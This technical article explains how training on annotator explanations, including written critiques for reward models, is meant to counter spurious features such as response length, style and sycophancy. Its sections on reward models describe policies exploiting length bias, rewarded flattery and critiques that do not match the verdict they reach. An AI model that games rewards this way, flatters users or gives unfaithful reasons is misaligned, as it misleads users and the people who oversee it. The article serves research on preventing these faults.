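# Learning from annotator explanations as a defense against spurious features

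## Spurious features, annotator explanations and reward models

Learning from annotator explanations is a group of machine-learning methods in which the people who label the training data also give their reasons, and the model trains on both the labels and the reasons. The reasons may be a few highlighted words or a written sentence. Early work in the 2000s aimed mainly to get more out of scarce labels, as Hartmann and Sonntag recount in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022). Another aim has since become at least as important. Researchers hope that a model trained on the reasons will be less likely to rely on a feature that merely happens to correlate with the label.

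That hope now extends to language models. Developers tune chatbots with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score or compare responses. These models tend to overrate answers that are long, neatly formatted or flattering, and some groups now train them on written critiques as well as preferences. Nearly two decades of experiments with ordinary classifiers are relevant to whether the critiques will help, but the results are mixed.

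### Spurious features

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the label should not depend on. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods it tested produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

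The pattern was real, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained its cause. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted.

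Accuracy on test data could not reveal the problem. Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the original datasets, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Their best model had an AUC of 0.857, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived about 86% of the time. It beat every other method they compared but still contained the asthma rule. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma predicted survival among them too, and removing the rule would, if anything, have lowered the score. People found the rule because they could read the model and knew some medicine. The original project also had a neural network that was more accurate than its readable models. The team knew how to repair the asthma rule but not what other rules of that kind the network had learned,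 so they declined to use it on patients.

Text classifiers have the same problem. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on film reviews and found that the word "Spielberg" counted as evidence of a positive review, since reviewers tend to like Steven Spielberg's films. The word still helps the classifier on new reviews from the same source. The error becomes visible only when someone scores the misleading cases separately, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg, or runs an out-of-distribution test. Such a test uses data that differ from the training data, often in a way that makes the shortcut fail.

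Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the label is for. Asthma was associated with a lower death rate in those hospitals, and using it would have been correct for a model built only to forecast deaths there. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the problem to the choice of target, because the doctors needed to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the records showed only outcomes under unequal care. Reward models raise the same difficulty, since an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more information.

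### Rationales, and being right for the right reasons

A rationale is any explanation an annotator gives for a label. The simplest form is the highlight, the part of the input the annotator marks as evidence. Hartmann and Sonntag reproduce an example from a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, and the second says that the child has brown hair. The label is "contradiction", and a natural highlight would cover "blond" and "brown hair".

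For the same item, the annotator wrote, in effect, that a blond child would not have brown hair. This is a free-text explanation, a sentence or more in the annotator's own words about why the label is right. It can include information that a highlight can't, such as the world knowledge that makes two marked phrases incompatible, because a highlight only shows which parts of the input matter.

The form of annotator explanation that matters for reward models is the critique, a written assessment of one or two model responses that gives reasons for a score or preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example with two responses meant to comfort a friend who has lost a job. In the human critique, the annotator faults the second response for lacking real empathy and for playing down the friend's pain by saying that everything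 happens for a reason.

All three are attempts to get a model to be "right for the right reasons". The phrase is from the title of *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which retells the pneumonia story with hospital readmission as the predicted outcome, where Caruana and colleagues have death. Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem. To make accurate models right for the right reasons, they added a training penalty on the model's sensitivity to parts of the input that an annotator had marked as irrelevant.

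### Reward models

Most reward models start from preference data. Each item consists of a prompt, two responses A and B, and a label saying which one the annotator preferred. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way to learn from such pairs, which borrows a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every response a score r. The probability that A beats B is then

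P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The percentage depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

A scalar reward model applies this formula directly. Developers take a language model, replace its word-predicting output with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimize the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The label records which response was preferred but not why, so the model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs. Wang and colleagues, in the paper with the job-loss critique, point out that if many of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even for prompts where neither matters.

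A generative reward model is an ordinary language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique, and then names the better response. It is usually trained with outcome-only training, which gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't. Writing a critique should in principle help the model by making it spell out what matters in the case at hand, but this training doesn't reward the quality of the critique. Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a bad argument seldom reaches the right number. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing is right half the time, and a poor critique that ends in the right verdict gets full reward.

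*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked for advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B to response A and gave checkable reasons: A left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags. The expert also noted that B failed to include the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, and its reasons included that B was labeled as under 100 characters, used emojis and labeled its options clearly. None of these matched any of the expert's four points. The larger o3 chose B too and matched three of the points, a difference that comparing only the models' verdicts would miss.

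The alternative is critique supervision, which trains the reward model on the reasons for a preference as well as on the preference.

### How a small error in the reward grows

Suppose that in some preference dataset the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs. Now take a reward model that measures length and reads nothing else, and let it give the longer answer in each pair a bonus of b points. Its average loss is

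−0.6 ln σ(b) − 0.4 ln σ(−b),

which is smallest when σ(b) = 0.6, that is, when b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. This model is right about 60% of the pairs without having read either answer, and it will be right about 60% of any test pairs from the same source. A generative reward model that always chose the longer answer and made up a critique to suit would earn an average of 0.6 under outcome-only training.

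The figure of 60% is realistic. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always choosing the longer response would pick the preferred response 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three public preference datasets. On the first dataset, which contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, a fully trained reward model reached only 61.5% accuracy.

A bonus of 0.405 might be harmless if the reward model only graded responses, but its main use is to train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model (the policy) so that its responses score highly, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward.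 If the starting policy is equally likely to give a short or a long answer, and only the long one gets the bonus, the optimal policy prefers the long answer by about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.04, the value in the standard runs of Singhal and colleagues, the odds are about 25,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a 60 to 40 preference in the data can become near certainty in the policy.

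Something like this happened in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, where training on the question-answering data lengthened the average response from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When they compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the learned reward with one that rewarded the policy for coming close to a target length. Its answers beat those of the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. The judges were language models and may have favored longer answers, so the result is better evidence about the reward than about what human readers would have preferred.

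Penalizing length, the obvious fix for length bias, can replace it with another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. Rationales are appealing partly because they identify what should count, so nobody has to find the shortcuts and block them one at a time.

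### Length, style and sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues also precisely define a spurious feature for reward models. A feature is spurious if the expected true quality of the response does not change with it when the prompt and all other tracked features of the response are held fixed. Nobody has access to true quality, so an audit should try to approximate this test.

The length shortcut is a preference for the longer response when the extra words add nothing of value. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared responses built to differ in quality. Always choosing the longer one would have been correct 99.3% of the time, while human annotators picked the better response in 66.9% of cases. A second round with the lengths reversed still could not separate a bias toward length from a preference for real substance. The bias can also favor shorter responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for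 Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models scored longer mathematical solutions lower.

A reward model uses the style shortcut when it scores a response higher for its formatting, politeness or tone in cases where these do not make it a better answer. The emojis in the advertising example are one case. Style is not clearly separate from length, and *SteerRM* (2026) lists length and verbosity alongside politeness and formatting as superficial attributes that mislead reward models.

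Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, and a reward model that learns to reward it has learned a shortcut. It can't be detected from the response alone, because it depends on what the user has said. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) therefore tests for it by keeping the text the same and changing whether the user claims to like or dislike it, which should not change the ratings. The paper also collects preferences from several language models guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and fits a reward model to them with a visible weight for each quality. The weight on sycophancy was positive with preferences from Google's Gemma, near zero with those from Qwen, and negative with those from GPT-OSS. In Gemma's case the labels themselves were at fault, as in the pneumonia records, so fitting them more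 accurately would only have reproduced the fault.

### What would count as evidence

The argument for critique supervision is that a critique such as "A leaves out the product's name" contains information that no preference label does, and a reward model that has to generate the same point can't succeed by relying on response length. People made much the same argument for highlights, and experiments have already tested it there.

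Those experiments differ in what they can establish. In some, the experimenters plant a misleading cue in the training data to measure how much the model relies on it. These show whether a method can work when somebody already knows where the shortcut is. Random-rationale controls replace the human rationales with random ones. If the model improves just as much, the content of the explanations did not cause the improvement. Out-of-distribution tests on ordinary text datasets are closer to real use, because nobody planted the shortcuts or warned the annotators about them.

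The most direct experiment for reward models would be to train two on the same preferences, one with critiques and one without, and then compare how much their rewards change when only the length, the style or the user's stated opinion varies. A better score on a standard benchmark would not show that critiques had reduced the reliance on spurious features, since the pneumonia model also had the best score.

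## How an explanation enters the training loss, and what theory predicts

A classifier learns by minimizing a loss, a number that is large when its predictions fit the labels badly. To train on explanations as well, most methods add a second term:

total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss.

The explanation loss is large when the model's behavior doesn't match the annotator's reasons, and λ sets its weight. Reasons aren't directly comparable to a network's internal numbers, so each method must choose a measurable quantity from the model to compare with the reason. The four main choices are the change in the model's score when the highlighted words are removed, the input gradient, the attention weights, and the probability the model assigns to the annotator's words.

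### Contrast examples

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews, where a single label covers hundreds of words without showing which ones justify it. They reasoned that if someone highlights the phrases that make a review positive, deleting one of them should make the review's score less positive.

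Their classifier was a support vector machine with a linear score w·x. Here x records which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occur in the review, scaled to a standard size, and w holds one weight for each. Ordinary training looks for small weights that give every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative review a score of −1 or below, with a charge for each shortfall. For every highlight, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example v by deleting the highlighted phrase, and they added the requirement

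y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ,

where y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin μ sets how far the score must move when the phrase disappears. A shortfall here also incurs a charge, at a rate of its own.

Because the score is linear, the left-hand side equals y w·(x − v), where x − v contains only the words that disappear when the highlight is removed. The requirement therefore amounts to treating each highlight as a small extra training document with the same label as the review, which made the method easy to run on standard software.

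One of the researchers highlighted an average of between eight and nine phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. With 1,600 reviews for training, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. Highlights on only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. Of the four people whose speed the team measured, three took roughly twice as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, and the fourth took more than four times as long. At double the time per review, labeling and highlighting 800 reviews takes about as long as only labeling 1,600, and it gave a modest gain in accuracy, 89.3% against 88.5%.

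These figures concern learning from fewer labels. They are weak evidence about shortcuts, since the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews. The added requirement also places no limit on the weight of any word outside the highlights, so a classifier could satisfy every contrast constraint and still count "Spielberg" as praise. Training discourages this only indirectly, because it favors small weights and the other words need less weight once the highlighted words move a review past the threshold.

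### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues measure the model's sensitivity to the features marked as irrelevant with the input gradient, which is large for a feature if a small change in it would alter the model's output. For N training examples with D input features each, and K classes, the full loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual label loss, in which ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The last term is weight decay, which pulls all the model's parameters θ toward zero. The middle term is a penalty that incorporates the explanation through the mask A. An entry Aₙ_d is 1 if the annotator marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The penalty does not apply to features with a 0, so unannotated examples get a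 row of zeros. If every entry is 1, the penalty becomes a general smoother that discourages sensitivity to all features. Each example has its own row because a feature may matter in one context and not in another.

The middle term uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities. Ross and colleagues chose this over the gradient of the probability itself because it worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests a reason. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class and z its log-odds. The gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, so it nearly vanishes when the model is confident. Penalizing it would therefore have little effect on a confident model, even one that relied heavily on a marked feature. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z, so it approaches the gradient of z in magnitude as confidence grows.

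The penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features, rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because an irrelevant feature should have a gradient of zero everywhere. No one knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Far from the decision boundary, even a relevant feature should have a small gradient, because a small change in it would not alter the answer. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since annotators make mistakes and a penalty still lets the model make some use of a wrongly marked feature.

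The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally choose such values by accuracy on validation data, but those data usually contain the same shortcut, so this procedure would favor a penalty too weak to remove it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the explanation loss are similar in size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but at far larger values the explanation loss outweighed the label loss so heavily that the model predicted no better than chance. The rule is attractive because it needs no out-of-distribution data, but it is a rule of thumb that they checked on data with a known shortcut.

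Another limit, which matters for reward models, is that the mask can only cover separate parts of the input, such as a patch in the corner of an image. Length is a property of the whole response, so an annotator who knows that length should not count has no particular words to mark. Sycophancy is just as hard to mark because it depends on what the user has said.

### Attention supervision

Many text models compute a vector hᵢ for each word and then decide how much each one contributes to the whole. They give each word a score sᵢ and turn the scores into attention weights,

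aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

which are positive and sum to 1. The weighted sum Σ aᵢhᵢ then represents the text. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) applied the same scheme to whole sentences, and described learning from annotators' highlights as a supervised version of attention.

Attention supervision compares these weights with a target built from the highlights. If an annotator highlighted d words, the target a* gives 1/d to each of them and 0 to every other word. The loss is

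L = label loss + λ Σᵢ a*ᵢ log(a*ᵢ / aᵢ),

where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) used exactly this form, with λ = 4 after tuning. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) added a rule for items that express no sentiment, where the target is uniform over all the words.

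In a ten-word sentence with two highlighted words, the target puts 0.5 of the attention on each highlighted word. A model that spreads its attention evenly puts 0.1 on each word, and the divergence is ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61. With 0.45 on each highlighted word, it falls to about 0.11. But a model that puts 0.89 on one highlighted word and 0.01 on the other scores about 1.67, slightly worse than the model that ignores the highlights. The target weights the highlighted words equally because the loss requires a specific value for each, even though annotators never claimed that the two words mattered equally. Ross and colleagues avoided this difficulty by shrinking gradients toward zero.

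*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, describes other losses based on squared error and both directions of the KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the model puts any attention on a word whose target is exactly 0, so it needs a softer target. Because the attention weights sum to 1, all of these losses lower attention on the remaining words when they raise it on the highlighted ones.

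### Self-rationalization

Highlights can be matched to words, but a free-text explanation has no such counterpart inside the model. Self-rationalization gets around this by training the model to write the explanation itself. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, state the objective as making the human labels y and explanations e jointly as probable as possible given the inputs x. That means maximizing the product of p(y, e | x) over the training set. The joint probability can be split in two ways:

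p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e), which explains first and then predicts, and

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y), which predicts first and then explains.

In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a land rover driving across a river and the second describes a vehicle crossing a river. The label is "entailment" and the explanation is that a land rover is a vehicle. A model of the first kind generates the explanation and then predicts the label from it, while a model of the second kind predicts the label first and then generates an explanation for it.

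A single language model can do both jobs by writing the label as its first token t₀ and the explanation as the tokens t₁ to t_l that follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a loss of this type, with some extra input. In its basic form it is

L = −log p(t₀ | x) − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to l.

The first term is the loss of an ordinary classifier. The explanation can affect the label only because the same parameters produce both. To write that a land rover is a vehicle, the network has to represent that fact somewhere, and researchers hope its choice of label will come to depend on it, but the loss doesn't require this. A model could pick "contradiction" because the second sentence contains the word "not", write a fluent explanation to match, and have a low loss on both terms.

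A model that explains before it predicts can still rely on a shortcut. Its label depends on the explanation, but the explanation depends on the input, so a shortcut can determine which explanation the model writes. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained a classifier on human explanations without the sentence pairs, and it recovered the label 97.9% of the time. Choosing such an explanation therefore nearly always determines the label too. Generative reward models also write before they decide, so shortcuts can influence them in the same way.

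Jang and Lukasiewicz compared the arrangements using the same type of language model. With explanations for the whole training set of sentence pairs, the joint model reached 90.9% accuracy and the explain-first model 89.2%, compared with 90.8% for a predictor trained without explanations. On a much smaller set of commonsense questions, the figures were about 64%, 56% and 65%, respectively. The explain-first model did worse because it learned to predict labels from human explanations but then had to rely on its own. Training it on machine-written explanations recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only brought it about level with that predictor. These results show that a model can learn to write good explanations without labeling more accurately. None of the tests removed a shortcut, so they don't show whether the explanations changed what the models relied on.

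An older proposal, from Zaidan and colleagues, ties the highlights more tightly to the classifier's weights by maximizing p(y | x) · p(r | x, y, θ), where r is the set of highlights and θ is the weights. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) developed such a model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. Under this objective, a large weight on "Spielberg" implies that annotators should often highlight the name. If they don't, the observed highlights become less probable, and training lowers the weight. This approach also requires modeling the annotators' habits, including their limited patience.

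### A linear example

A small calculation shows what a penalty on a marked feature can and can't do. Suppose a reward model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures useful content and x₂ measures length, and the correct score is 2x₁. In the training data x₁ and x₂ are always identical, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit the data perfectly. Weight decay picks the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂². In a linear model the input gradient for length is just w₂, so marking length as irrelevant adds λw₂², and the quantity to minimize is

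w₁² + (1 + λ)w₂², subject to w₁ + w₂ = 2.

The solution is w₂ = 2/(2 + λ) and w₁ = 2 − w₂. At λ = 0 the weights are equal, (1, 1). Weight decay in linear regression generally produces this equal split; *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* notes that k identical predictors each get 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone. At λ = 8 the weights are (1.8, 0.2). A padded response with no content, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, therefore scores 1 at λ = 0 and 0.2 at λ = 8.

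We now add a third feature x₃, the use of bullet points, which is also identical to x₁ in training and which nobody has marked. The weights must still sum to 2. The table gives the solutions, with λ = 8 wherever there is a penalty.

| Features | Penalty on | Content | Length | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Two | length | 1.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Three | nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
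| Three | length | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Three | length and bullet points | 1.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the fourth row, the penalty has reduced the weight on length as intended, but half of the lost weight has moved to bullet points, which an audit of length alone would miss. An empty response that is long and full of bullets scored 1.33 before the penalty and still scores 1.05 after it. A stronger penalty would help little, because content and bullet points remain interchangeable and always get equal weight. With k unmarked proxies, the weight on content can never exceed 2/(k + 1). Lamparth and colleagues saw a broadly similar shift when their length penalty made responses more confident in tone.

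Annotators can instead mark what should count. Suppose that, in the style of Zaidan and colleagues, training requires the score to fall by at least 1.8 when the content is removed. Then w₁ must be at least 1.8, and length and bullet points get 0.1 each, without anyone having to think of bullet points. This result depends on the size of the required margin. A margin of 0.5 would have changed nothing, because content already had a weight of 0.67. Zaidan and colleagues tuned their margin on held-out reviews, but here held-out data from the same source could not help choose it, since every split of the weights fits those data equally well.

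*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies a more general version of the problem, in which only some of the true causes of the label are known. It examines penalties that mostly shrink the weights on features outside the known set. In linear simulations, the penalties removed a shortcut that was correlated only with the known causes. When the shortcut was also correlated with unknown causes, all but one penalty failed. One common penalty, which favors using few features, led the model to put weight on the shortcut because that single feature could replace two real ones. The penalty that succeeded relied on the experimenters specifying that the shortcut had almost no effect of its own.

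Even a marked feature may keep some influence. In the linear example, the weight on length approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) gives a theory of when this happens, for penalties on features whose relation to the label varies between training environments. In its simplest model, a feature's influence is a product wθ of two parameters, as in a two-layer network. With the feature's predictive signal set to 1, weight decay to 0.1 and the other constants to 1, the influence is 0.9 without a penalty. A penalty on w² lowers it to 0.1 at strength 8 and to exactly zero at strength 9.9. A penalty on (wθ)² also lowers it to 0.1 at strength 8, but at 9.9 it is still 0.08, and no finite strength removes it. The input gradient in this model is wθ, so the squared gradient penalty also leaves some influence at any finite strength.

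Some remaining weight on a spurious feature need not be disastrous. The reward model discussed earlier gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.405. Cutting that bonus to a fifth, as in the two-feature example, would lower the optimal policy's odds of a long answer at β = 0.04 from about 25,000:1 to about 7.6:1. An unmarked proxy with most of the weight is a more serious problem, because policy training would amplify it at full strength.

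### Fewer labels or fewer shortcuts

Learning theory gives a clear reason why explanations should help, but it concerns scarce labels rather than spurious features. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as a constraint that rules out some of the models a learner could choose. It bounds the error of the chosen model by the sum of three quantities: the error of the best model that satisfies or nearly satisfies the constraints, a measure of how varied the remaining models are, and a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. Good explanations reduce the variety, so the learner needs fewer labels to pick a good model. Wrong explanations can rule out all the good models, which raises the first quantity.

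For linear models, explanations can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If an explanation fixes the direction of the weights to within an angle τ and there are many features, the variety term is multiplied by about sin τ. An angle of 0.1 radians (roughly 6 degrees) cuts the term to about a tenth, which would otherwise take a hundred times as many labels. The benefit fades when labels are plentiful, as Pukdee and colleagues observed in their simulations.

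These results are limited to new data from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut still works. Ruling out a model that uses a shortcut may raise the error on such data. The theory predicts a gain in accuracy on ordinary test data, like the one in the film-review experiment, whether or not the model has dropped any shortcut. Pukdee and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a model that satisfies the constraints on enough sample inputs will nearly satisfy them on new inputs. This guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source, so it does not rule out a serious failure of the gradient penalty.

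### Flat at the training points, steep in between

Suppose every training response is either short (x₂ = 0) or long (x₂ = 1), and the model's score includes the term

g(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³.

This term is 0 for short responses and 1 for long ones, so a long response scores one point higher than an otherwise identical short one. The term's derivative, 6x₂ − 6x₂², is zero at both lengths, so the gradient penalty is zero on every training example. The model still relies on length as much as it would if the score rose linearly. The score rises only at intermediate lengths, where there are no training examples and therefore no penalty.

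Heo, Piratla and colleagues analyzed this gap between local and global insensitivity in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). A straight line that is flat at one point is flat everywhere, so the penalty works if the model can't bend much. Their first theorem makes this precise for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a length scale for each feature controls how quickly the function can vary. They fitted one to data with a relevant feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂, and required the derivative with respect to x₂ to be zero at every training point. They then derived a lower bound on how much the output changes when x₂ moves by δ, which is proportional to δ·α/β, where α/β is the expected value of 1/(length scale)². The derivation assumes a small step that starts well away from the training points, where a derivative measured at those points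 is least informative.

The bound is small only if α/β is small and the length scales are long, which requires a very smooth function. In principle, one could require smoothness only along the shortcut, but a deep network has no separate control for each feature, and weight decay smooths the response to both content and length. Heo and colleagues derived a similar result for a two-layer network, in which the possible change grows with the size of the weights and the distance from the training example. The gradient penalty can therefore force a choice between leaving part of the shortcut in place and weakening the response to the features that matter.

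Their alternative is to perturb the irrelevant features and require the model to keep giving the right label. The loss becomes

L = Σₙ [ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max over ε of ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ)],

where ℓ is the label loss, the mask mₙ limits the perturbation ε to features marked as irrelevant, and ε has a maximum size. (Here α is only a weight on the second term.) The curve g fails this test at once if the perturbations are large enough to turn a short response into a long one. The second theorem gives an upper bound on the model's sensitivity to the shortcut, and the bound is proportional to a coverage gap C. This is the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. Better perturbation training shrinks C without any extra smoothing. The theorem doesn't promise that training will succeed in shrinking it,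 however, and the maximum over ε is hard to find when many features are irrelevant.

The approximation that takes the least compute replaces the maximum with an average over random perturbations. Heo and colleagues analyzed this in a linear regression with D irrelevant features, all exactly equal to the target y in training, and one relevant feature that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. With random perturbations of variance 1, each irrelevant feature gets a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant one gets K/(D + K). For K = 10, a single irrelevant feature has 9% of the total weight, ten together have half, and ninety have 90%. Because the perturbations are independent, they cancel out in an average over many features, so the average of ninety perturbed copies predicts y more precisely than the one relevant feature does.

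One stronger approximation searches step by step for the worst perturbation. Another computes bounds guaranteed to contain every possible output, but it scales poorly to large networks. Heo and colleagues recommend combining either with the gradient penalty. Perturbations reach inputs away from the training points, while the gradient penalty acts on all the marked features at once and needs no search. In most of their experiments, the combinations did better than either part alone.

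The linear result supports only part of that argument. In a linear model, adding random noise of variance σ² to the marked features increases the expected squared error by exactly σ² times the sum of their squared weights, which is a gradient penalty. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) finds a similar result for networks, where noise aimed at shortcut features acts as a gradient penalty plus a curvature penalty that is zero wherever the network is locally linear. Adding a gradient penalty of strength λ to the regression above therefore has the same effect as adding more noise. It lowers the irrelevant features' share from D/(D + K) to D/(D + (1 + λ)K), so with K = 10, D = 90 and λ = 8 the share falls from 90% to 50%. The two methods complement each other only where the model is not locally linear.

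For a reward model, the equivalent of a perturbation would be a rewrite that changes a response's length but not its quality. Random noise can't produce such a rewrite, so someone has to write or check it.

### Completeness, faithfulness and learnability

Incomplete annotations affect each mechanism differently. A mask of irrelevant features must include every shortcut, or the model will shift weight to one that the mask missed. If the mask instead covers everything outside the highlights, the highlights must contain all the genuine evidence, because the penalty will suppress whatever they leave out. Attention supervision also needs complete highlights, since its target is zero for every unmarked word. With contrast examples, a phrase that nobody highlighted produces no constraint, so the method only loses some information. A free-text explanation that omits a reason likewise provides less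 information without misleading the model, but it also does nothing to exclude a shortcut.

Real highlights are incomplete. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and individual annotators averaged from 5 to more than 11 highlights per review. The least thorough annotator marked about 40% of the phrases that the most thorough one did, counting any overlap as a match. The unmarked text also contained useful evidence. A classifier trained on reviews with the highlights removed did worse than one trained on full reviews, but better than one trained on the highlights alone.

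Faithfulness requires that the quantity in the explanation loss reflect what the model uses. Contrast examples do this well because they measure how the score responds to an actual deletion. An input gradient describes the model exactly in the immediate neighborhood of an input, but may be misleading farther away. Attention weights are less direct because, by the time a network computes them, its earlier layers have usually mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. A high weight on "enchanting" may therefore let through information about "Spielberg". *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, notes that this mixing makes attention hard to interpret, and cites evidence that a model can easily learn deceptive attention weights. Attention supervision could then produce weights that look human without changing what the model relies on. In self-rationalization,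 the written reason is even more loosely linked to the label.

Finally, the model must be able to learn the true feature from the data it has. Ross and colleagues illustrated this with tiny images that a model could classify by either of two rules. The easy rule was that the four corner pixels matched, which can happen in four ways. The harder rule was that three pixels in the top row all differed, which can happen in 24 ways. When the penalty ruled out the corners and the training set was small, accuracy was lower than with no penalty, because the model could no longer use the easy rule and had too few examples to learn the harder one. The problem is worse for reward models, which can easily measure length but may be unable to check a factual claim. An annotator's remark that one claim is false does not enable the model to check the next one.

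## Experiments with a planted misleading cue

Planting a cue lets experimenters know exactly where it is and how well it predicts the label. They add a cue that correlates with the label in the training data, then train one model with explanations and another without. At test time they remove the cue, scramble it or make it point to the wrong label. A model that relied on the cue loses accuracy, and experimenters judge the defense by the share of that loss it prevents. Most of the early work used images, but other groups have planted punctuation marks in texts and biases in the preference data of a reward model called Con-J.

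Success with a planted cue shows that a defense can work when the explanation excludes a known cue. It can't show that the defense would also work against unknown cues or cues entangled with the real evidence, because the experimenters add the planted cue to data that already contain enough separate evidence to predict the label correctly.

### Gray squares and flower measurements

Ross and colleagues tested their input-gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, their version of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Every image has a small gray square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same network trained and tested on ordinary MNIST reached 96% test accuracy. With the squares marked as irrelevant,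 the penalty raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST to the same level as on ordinary MNIST.

Each of the 100 rows in their second dataset, Iris-Cancer, combined 30 measurements of a breast tumor with four measurements of an iris flower, matched so that the flower's species corresponded to the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits, a network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows that included the flower measurements and 81% on rows without them. When the penalty covered the flower measurements, accuracy was almost identical with and without them.

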